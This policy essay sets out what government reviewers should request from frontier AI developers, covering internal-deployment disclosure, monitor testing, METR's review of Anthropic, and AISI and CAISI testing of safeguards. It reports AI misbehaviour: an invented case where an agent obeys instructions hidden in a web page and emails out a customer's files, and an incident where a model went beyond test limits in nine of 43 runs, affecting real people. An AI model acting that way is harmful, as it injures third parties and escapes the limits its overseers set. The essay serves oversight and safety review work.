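Developers often use a model for their own research before releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on models that do "privileged" work, such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models. It includes models that the public can also use, because a released model can still damage its successor if staff let it edit the training code. A request limited to unreleased models would miss this risk.

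Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories, and each carries some risk for the developer.

On capabilities, they would ask how the internal model differs from public ones and how much computing power the company uses to run it. The answer could reveal the company's research strategy, or push rivals to speed up if they saw a large shift towards internal use. On usage, they would ask what work the model does, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Companies may worry that answering would expose their methods or attract criticism for weak oversight.

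The questions on safety mitigations cover safeguards and attempts to defeat them, and detailed answers could help attackers. The governance questions cover who can use the model, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Charnock and colleagues warn that these questions could lead companies to examine themselves less closely, to avoid having to disclose what they find. Their general remedy is for companies to publish summaries and give the details privately to regulators or trusted outside reviewers.

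They recommend a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. To define a significant change, they cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that developers report whenever something invalidates the previous safety case. This is a good trigger because it ties reporting to the argument the reviewer accepted. But the developer may not notice such a change, so the 90-day limit is also useful.

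For companies that find the full list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
2. How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards are in place?
4. What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review, and how?

They chose these four questions partly because answering them puts little burden on companies. As a result, none of the four covers what has gone wrong or whether anyone has tried to defeat the safeguards. A company could answer all four well even if its monitor missed most misbehaviour.

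A reviewer should also ask the developer to test its monitor. The developer can plant 200 examples of misbehaviour among normal work and count how many trigger an alert. If 184 do, the monitor has caught 92%. But if staff read only a random half of the alerts in time, they catch about 46%. The result may not hold for the next model, so the developer should repeat the test for each new one.

The question about human review needs a similar addition, because an expert who approves a change after ten seconds still counts as having reviewed it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a later version of their question could cover how many defects reviewers find. A government could ask the developer for that number now.

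Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because written statements leave a record that others can use if the claims turn out to be false. That seems too optimistic, because a record deters a company only if somebody is likely to discover the truth, which is hard when the company holds all the evidence.

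### Before and after release

By the time of release, the steps of the review determine most of what to ask for. The developer should identify the exact versions of the model and safeguards it tested and those it will release. For each important test, it should send the design and a spreadsheet of raw results with one row per attempt, showing the date, model version, tools, time limit, outcome and who or what scored it. A reviewer can recalculate a failure rate from those rows but not from a chart in a PDF. The developer should also list the tests it abandoned and explain why.

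After release, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or security measures its operator set. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for training and testing, but they say it may also apply to agents in wider use.

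The definition is a sensible start, but a reviewer who copied it into a request would leave two gaps. First, the developer could decide that an awkward event was too minor to count as "significant". Asking for near misses as well lets the reviewer see where the developer drew the line. Second, the agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them by emailing out a customer's files, that isn't a control incident under this definition, so the reviewer should ask about hijacked agents separately.

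### A request for an invented model

Suppose the chatbot's developer is planning a more capable successor called Heron, an agent that can write and run code. The company will first use Heron for its own research, then release it to the public with a filter for harmful requests. The deadlines and thresholds below are also invented. Some laws set their own deadlines, which would take priority.

| Stage | Claim to check | What the developer sends | Form | When to report a change |
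|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Small trial runs give fair warning of what Heron will be able to do | Planned computing and training method, forecasts from the trial runs, results that would stop training | Short report, a month before training starts | Before computing goes more than 20% over plan |
| During training | The training tasks don't reward cheating | Flawed tasks found and repaired; 50 other tasks chosen by the reviewer | Spreadsheet and original task files | Within 7 days of finding a new kind of cheating |
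| During training | Heron can't leave its closed environment | Results of attacks on the environment, network settings, escapes and near misses | Report and original logs | Within 24 hours of an escape |
| Training and internal use | A monitor covers every run | All runs, with computing used and whether the monitor was on | Monthly spreadsheet, one row per run | Within 3 days of finding an unmonitored run |
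| Internal use | Staff catch misbehaviour in time | Results for 200 planted examples; response times for all alerts | Spreadsheet, one row per example or alert | Before a new version of Heron or the monitor goes into use |
| Internal use | Experts check Heron's changes to training code | Share checked, time spent, defects found; 30 changes chosen by the reviewer | Two-page summary and original records | Within 7 days if the share falls below 90% |
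| Training and internal use | Senior staff considered the objections | Dissent report, the team's response, each leader's decision | Unedited originals | Within 7 days of a new written objection |
| Before release | The filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests | All filter tests, including abandoned ones; report by skilled outside attackers | Spreadsheet, one row per attempt, with version numbers | Before release, if the model, filter or access route changes |
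| After release | The filter still works | Methods that got past it, time taken to fix each, results of repeat tests | Monthly spreadsheet | Within 24 hours of finding a method that works repeatedly |
| After release | The developer notices harm and acts on it | Incidents, near misses and hijacked agents | One row per event, with logs on request | First notice within 24 hours, full account within 30 days |

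Some of this material, such as working methods for getting past the filter, would be dangerous to send. The developer could let reviewers read it on a secure computer at its offices.

### How much to ask for

A developer can easily satisfy a narrow request without revealing a problem. If the reviewer asks only whether Heron's filter passed its test, the developer can say yes, and the reviewer won't learn that the test left out business customers.

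Very broad requests also fail, because they produce more material than reviewers can read. Suppose Heron makes 200,000 runs in a month and the reviewer asks for every transcript. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of one person's work. Mulani and Whittlestone planned a pilot team of one policy manager and two subject experts. A team of that size would end up reading only the transcripts the developer put first.

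The best compromise is to ask for a complete list of records but the contents of only some. For Heron, the developer would send a spreadsheet listing all 200,000 runs, which a reviewer can sort in minutes. If it shows that 3,000 runs had no monitor, the reviewer can request 40 transcripts from those runs and 60 from the rest, and read all 100 in about 17 hours. Without the list, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have a 22% chance of including no unmonitored runs. The developer must also keep the other transcripts, in case the first 100 raise questions.

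A developer could still leave runs off the list, deliberately or by accident. Computing figures can help check whether the list is complete, though Mulani and Whittlestone wanted them mainly to help officials forecast future capabilities. If the listed runs add up to 8.5 million hours of chip time and the company's computing records show 10 million, the reviewer should ask about the difference, which may have an innocent explanation such as crashed jobs. The check would reveal a large missing run but could easily miss a few thousand short ones.

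Broad requests also affect which tests developers choose to run. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that companies might avoid tests that could reveal risks if they had to hand over the results. They suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, and possibly some protection from legal liability. A promise not to punish a company just because a test found a problem seems reasonable, but protecting a company that found the problem and released the model anyway would remove much of the reason for requesting the results. Specifying some tests in the request, as the Heron table does with the planted examples, also helps because the company can't then skip those tests to avoid finding problems.

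Mulani and Whittlestone also warned against several government bodies sending companies identical requests, which wastes engineers' time and may lower the quality of their answers. Reviewers can shorten their own lists of requests too. For each item, they should write down what answer would change their recommendation, and drop the item if they can't think of one. Requests for complete lists are an exception, because they are meant to reveal problems nobody has thought of yet.

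The developer may not answer everything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will give access to new models before release or disclose incidents. The request form should make the developer mark each item "attached", "we don't have this" or "we have this but won't share it". If Heron's developer has never tested its monitor with planted misbehaviour, it can run the test and send the results. If it has the results but won't share them, the reviewer should tell the decision-maker and treat the claim about the monitor as unsupported.

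## What reviewers learn from documents and from inside access

A developer can answer requests like these by sending documents or by letting reviewers in to look for themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried both with the risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. Although METR isn't a regulator and can't stop a release, its work gives government reviewers a good idea of what they could learn inside a developer and what they should agree on before they start.

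### Two reviews of one risk report

The first review appeared on 20 October and covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight".

On 5 November METR published two linked documents about a different risk, that AI models will speed up the research that produces their successors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the size of the speed-up. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what Anthropic had written about the risk.

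The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did the November work from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

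| | 20 October | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated research |
| Evidence | Internal risk report | Internal risk report, other company data, interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The two reviews covered different risks, so we can't tell from them how much the extra access mattered. A fairer comparison is with METR's May review of the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) worked from that report and some non-public material, and found serious faults. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the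 risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

Reviewers can find a miscounted answer and a gap in an argument by reading carefully. But METR needed much more of Anthropic's data to measure the speed-up that the company's argument had not accounted for.

Readers also can't tell what a developer left out of a document. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much Anthropic had revealed in its 186-page report in August, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

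### What METR found inside Anthropic

Most of the METR team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then, and the result depended heavily on the method of comparison.

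| Analysis | Speed-up | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8, from uncertainty in each model's score |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different assumptions, such as how task difficulty varies |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times | No range given here |

A decision-maker who saw only the first row would think the estimate was more certain than it is. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

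METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Its tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On that guess, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or 1.8 times the earlier rate. If the pace rose to 1.3 times the earlier rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times, and if it tripled, to 2.6 times. This calculation assumes that the effects of different causes add together. It also understates AI's total effect, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

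Inside access helped most with models the public had never seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave METR these models' benchmark scores and the dates on which most employees could start using them. The dates let METR place the unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. The newer models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

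Staff gave competing explanations in the interviews. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tested far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the training run, so an official who heard only the 12-times figure could badly misjudge the company's overall progress.

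METR's access had limits too. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems. Midway through the eleven weeks METR spent in the company's records, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

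### The public wording and the private wording

Anthropic describes its early warning threshold for automated research as progress at twice the rate before AI assistance. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These two judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

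In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

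The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, and the company expressed some doubt in public. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the claim because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. But a reader couldn't tell whether the company's estimate was 1.3 or 1.97, a difference that matters a great deal when the threshold is 2.

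Suppose the true speed-up follows a bell curve around the best estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). If the best estimate is 1.5, there is about a 5% chance that the true figure exceeds 2. If it is 1.97, the chance is about 46%. If the reviewer lowers the 1.97 estimate to 1.8 because the company thinks its own figure is too high, the chance is still 25%. A developer could write "not yet by a factor of 2" in all three situations.

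METR could have noticed the difference in wording from the private report alone, without eleven weeks inside Anthropic. A government reviewer could request that report and compare it with the public one in a day or two. Anthropic set a precedent when it shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewer should mark every place where the public report replaces a number with an adjective, reduces a range to a single figure or omits a doubt, then ask the developer why.

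### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

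Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. There is also a safety argument for withholding them, because if the danger is that AI research will speed up too much, publishing ways to speed it up could add to that danger.

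METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The redactions therefore don't necessarily mean that Anthropic was hiding proof of something alarming. But a second expert is most likely to disagree with the first when the evidence is ambiguous.

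Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own views. Companies could then learn from one another's safety work, independent scientists could help develop standards, and readers could distinguish a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. Cotra accepted that companies would need some redactions to protect intellectual property.

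Anthropic's reason for withholding material is convincing for techniques that a rival could copy, but weaker for forecasts and bottlenecks. A rival who saw a forecast that progress will double again would learn little about how to achieve it, though they might decide to hurry. Governments would want that forecast so they could prepare. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was of each kind, because only Anthropic and METR have seen it.

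A government could ease the dispute without publishing the unredacted draft. Its specialists could read METR's draft under a duty of secrecy, then state publicly whether they agreed with its conclusions and whether the redactions were reasonable. The public would still have to trust those specialists, but would no longer rely on a single evaluator chosen by the company.

### What carries over to government reviewers

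Most of METR's methods would work just as well for a government team. Such a team can compare the two versions of a report, ask when staff first used each model, interview people who disagree, and analyse the same data in several ways.

The staffing needed would be manageable but significant. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 weeks of one person's work. To repeat that work twice a year at five developers, a government would need around six full-time specialists for just one type of risk.

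METR's relationship with Anthropic is less applicable to government. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October, while METR was still working on research speed-up, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

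Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticised the comparison with banks, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. On independence, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees.

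METR does disclose such problems. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help readers judge its report, but they don't answer Gyges's point about authority, because METR still depends on companies for access, while a bank can't turn its supervisor away for asking an awkward question.

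Employing reviewers in government would solve some of these problems. Civil servants don't need a developer's goodwill to keep their salaries, and a decision-maker can read evidence that the public can't. But when access depends on a voluntary agreement, the developer can still withdraw it, whoever employs the reviewer. Gyges's third objection would therefore also apply to the AI Security Institute (AISI).

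A government also shouldn't count METR's agreement as a fully independent second opinion. METR lists AISI as a partner and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, so the same people may have shaped both reviews.

### Terms to settle before the review starts

The reviewer and the developer should first write down the scope, naming the models, the dates and the questions. They should also agree on what happens if the developer withdraws a question, as Anthropic did with the check on computing power. The reviewer should be free to tell the decision-maker which question the developer withdrew and when, and should treat any claim that depended on the answer as unsupported.

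The access agreement should list the records, systems and people the reviewer can see, and should include both versions of any risk report. The reviewer should choose whom to interview, since a manager might send only people who share the official view. If the safety case depends on what an unreleased model can do, the reviewer needs the right to test that model. Some refusals will be reasonable, so the simplest safeguard is a log of every request, with the answer or the reason for refusing. The decision-maker should know, for example, if a developer refused three of 60 requests and all three concerned the same monitor.

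METR's right to disclose redactions is a good minimum. A government should also require a written reason for each one, because redactions that keep information from attackers deserve different treatment from those that keep it from competitors. It should also ask for the number of redactions. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had to judge which redactions mattered enough to mention, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific note. The decision-maker's copy should have no redactions unless a law requires them.

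Review terms should separately give government reviewers the right to say that important evidence is missing, because a developer doesn't have to redact what it never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

The developer shouldn't have a veto over publication, because a veto makes even the published reviews harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers write ten reports, four of them critical, and developers block three of the critical ones. The public sees one critical report out of seven and concludes that 14% of reviews find serious problems, when the true figure is 40%. METR's pilot also offered companies a "silent exit option", which could distort the published record in the same way. Anthropic didn't use the veto it held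 over the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

Developers need a chance to correct mistakes. In the pilot, METR sent them a draft a week before its planned publication date, explicitly as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response. A government could do the same, and have an official who works for neither the developer nor the review team make any final decision about withholding a dangerous detail.

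Finally, they need a procedure for disagreements. METR could publish its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, but it could not make the company act on it. In a government review, the developer should have perhaps ten days to reply in writing. The reviewer's findings and the developer's reply should then go unedited to the decision-maker, who records a decision and the reasons for it. For an early warning threshold, the agreement should require the developer to act as though the threshold has been crossed if the reviewer finds that plausible, until someone shows otherwise. This may mean a few weeks of extra precautions after a false alarm, but missing a real crossing would defeat the purpose of having a warning.

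The reviewer must also be able to warn of problems before the final report is ready. METR published its doubts about the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date they applied to. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made progress in that time that used to take it more than seven months.

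## Voluntary agreements and early access to models

METR could examine Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed, and a government often needs the developer's agreement to test a model before its release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't legally demand a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. AISI has had very deep access to some models this way, but in September 2026 it failed to get access to one of the most capable.

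### How a voluntary channel works

Governments and developers usually begin with a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what they intend to do. The American institute that later became CAISI signed the US government's first such agreements with AI companies in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. DSIT has published Britain's terms with two developers in its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and its later *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). The Australian Government (2026) has signed a similar document with Anthropic.

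| Agreement | What the government gets | Force and duration |
|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and with Anthropic, August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release | Voluntary |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and security risks | Not legally binding, no end date |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for AISI, and information on signs of faster AI progress | Not legally binding, 36 months |
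| Australia with Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges with safety bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute | No legal effect |

The British and Australian texts don't set a number of days for testing, list the records a company will hand over, or explain what happens if it refuses. They are also a poor guide to how much access a government will get. The memorandum with Anthropic doesn't mention testing before release, yet Anthropic gave AISI very deep access later that year. In 2026, under the same memorandum, the company released a model without AISI's tests.

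The technical teams therefore have to settle the details themselves. For Heron, the invented coding agent, they might agree on these steps:

1. Each side names an engineer who can answer technical questions and a manager who can approve access.
2. The developer gives the testers two nearly final versions of Heron, one with its filter and one without.
3. The testers have four weeks, counted from the day their accounts work.
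4. They report each flaw privately as soon as they can reproduce it.
5. The developer fixes the flaw, and the testers try the same attack and variations of it on the repaired version.
6. After release, both sides publish what the testers examined, what they found and what remains unfixed, leaving out working methods of attack.

The third step is the easiest to neglect. If finding a flaw, fixing it and testing again takes a week, a two-week window allows only two rounds. A developer that opens the accounts on Thursday and releases Heron on Monday keeps a promise of "access before release" but leaves no time to fix a serious flaw. Some tests also take a long time to run. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range lasted almost two days.

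### The joint testing of 2025

The best public example of such a channel is AISI and CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September, describe this work. The companies shared much more with AISI and CAISI than an ordinary customer would see.

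| What the testers received | From | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of safeguards | Both | Testers can find weaknesses while the design is easy to change |
| Versions of the models with fewer or no safeguards | Both | Testers can measure the model's abilities separately from its protections |
| Internal guidance on forbidden content | Both | Testers can tell a real failure from a permitted answer |
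| The written reasoning of models that watch for misuse | OpenAI | Testers can see why a monitor missed something |
| Scores from the safeguards as they ran | Anthropic | Testers can see how close a request came to triggering a block |
| Details of known weaknesses | Anthropic | Testers don't waste time finding them again |

In May, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The tests covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. AISI looked for weaknesses in a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested it again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI built special configurations for the tests and switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

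AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI fixed parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers, the smaller models that detect harmful content.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, then tested the released version in July. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit the flaws. After further analysis, it built an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A tester with only a few days might have recorded the flaws as harmless. CAISI found them in a product people were already using, so even a good access arrangement can lead to its most useful findings after release.

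Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers Anthropic uses to block attempts to get around its safeguards, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness. At critical times the teams were in contact every day. The testers also pointed out where Anthropic might need more evidence for its account of the threats, which is close to reviewing a safety case.

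These are the companies' own accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received non-public tools and details of safeguards, but referred readers to the companies' websites for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same two weeks later. The public therefore learned the results of government tests from the companies being tested, and neither company published failure rates from before and after the fixes.

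AISI's closest statement to an overall verdict, as OpenAI reported it, was that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack that worked across many harmful requests took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts, so OpenAI's monitoring would probably have flagged a real attacker and eventually led to a ban. That is plausible, but OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, so the tests didn't show how quickly a ban would come or whether the attacker could open another account.

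The collaboration also continued despite a change in politics. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* noted that experts were then questioning whether the two governments and the companies still prioritized technical safety enough. Engineers on both sides had practical reasons to continue, because the companies got free expert testing and the institutes learned how the newest safeguards worked.

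### Joint research with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test its most capable models since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). In December 2025 the two organisations added a research agreement, under which they share models, data and ideas and publish joint papers. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists the first research topics as AI's effects on the economy and ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google DeepMind also listed the social and emotional effects of AI.

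The work on monitoring could help AISI review safety cases that depend on monitors. But the agreement makes AISI a partner of a company it tests. In *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, Kahn (2025) asked how AISI would stay objective. William Isaac, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, didn't answer directly. He said the research was separate from the two organisations' other dealings, involved no payment, and concerned future questions instead of current models. He also said the researchers would publish their results.

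Publishing the joint research lets outsiders check it, but doesn't help them judge whether AISI is too lenient when it tests Gemini, Google DeepMind's main model. AISI could stop researchers who write papers with the company from reviewing Google DeepMind's safety cases, but with so few technical staff, it would sometimes exclude the person who best understood the subject.

The wider memorandum creates a bigger conflict. As well as promising AISI access, it covers a version of Gemini for England's national curriculum, possible use of Gemini across government, and priority access to Google DeepMind's scientific tools for British researchers. Its terms address favouritism in procurement by stating that taking part neither helps nor harms Google when it competes for government contracts. But AISI is part of DSIT, the department that signed the memorandum, and a department that wants Gemini in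 schools has a reason to hope that AISI finds nothing wrong with it.

### The dispute over access in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI hadn't tested the model, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out before a release. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, American testers did receive the model, and AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week.

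On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports a senior official as saying that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the company declined to comment, so the request is the likely but unconfirmed reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.

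By then the companies had also released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September. The request reportedly covered these models too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) says the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The White House and the companies didn't immediately respond to questions about the report, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

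News of the reversal came 17 days after news of the request, when Mythos 5.1 had already been in use for 40 days. The reversal allowed companies to share their models with AISI but did not require them to. The channel to OpenAI was working by 1 December, when AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The American government was reasonably concerned about theft. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous in the wrong hands, and every extra organisation that holds it is another place it could be stolen from. But testing in sequence takes longer than testing in parallel, and the US review didn't delay the releases, so AISI lost its chance to test the models first. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* with the UK, the two governments had also agreed to strengthen the partnership between CAISI and AISI and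 to exchange staff, but that agreement didn't protect AISI's access either.

Testers can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in the AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts, the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice for cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. A developer can therefore fairly ask a government how it will contain the model. Before testing, the two sides should agree on who can stop a run, who warns the people affected, and who pays for any damage.

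### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers broader evidence than the 2026 dispute, which is a single episode. Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, had made eight commitments to the White House, including one to share information about risks with governments and other companies. Two researchers independently scored every company on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

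The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple worst, with 13%. The four indicators on information sharing produced very different results.

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or other mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
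| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

Every company met the first indicator by belonging to a consortium run by the American institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last indicator, because of their memoranda with the institute.

Two out of 16 is probably too low, because a zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence, and the companies hadn't promised to publish any on this point. Google scored zero, for instance, although Google DeepMind has since said that AISI had been testing its models throughout 2024. The two positive scores are also less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues gave them for agreements that allowed access and didn't measure how much information the companies shared. The scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, partly because the commitments were vague.

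The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. A government could easily mistake such a result for proof that its agreement worked.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies promise in 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18% overall and 20% for risk governance, which included transparency. A company that copied the best governance practice of each of its rivals would score 75%, so most companies could promise far more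 without inventing new practices.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. If Heron's developer promises to "share relevant findings with governments as appropriate", it can share nothing and still keep the promise. If it promises to send AISI the results of every filter test 20 working days before release, anyone at AISI can check whether it did. The study scored written commitments, not behaviour, so a company with a vague framework may still share a great deal, though it can stop without breaking any promise.

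### The White House Accord

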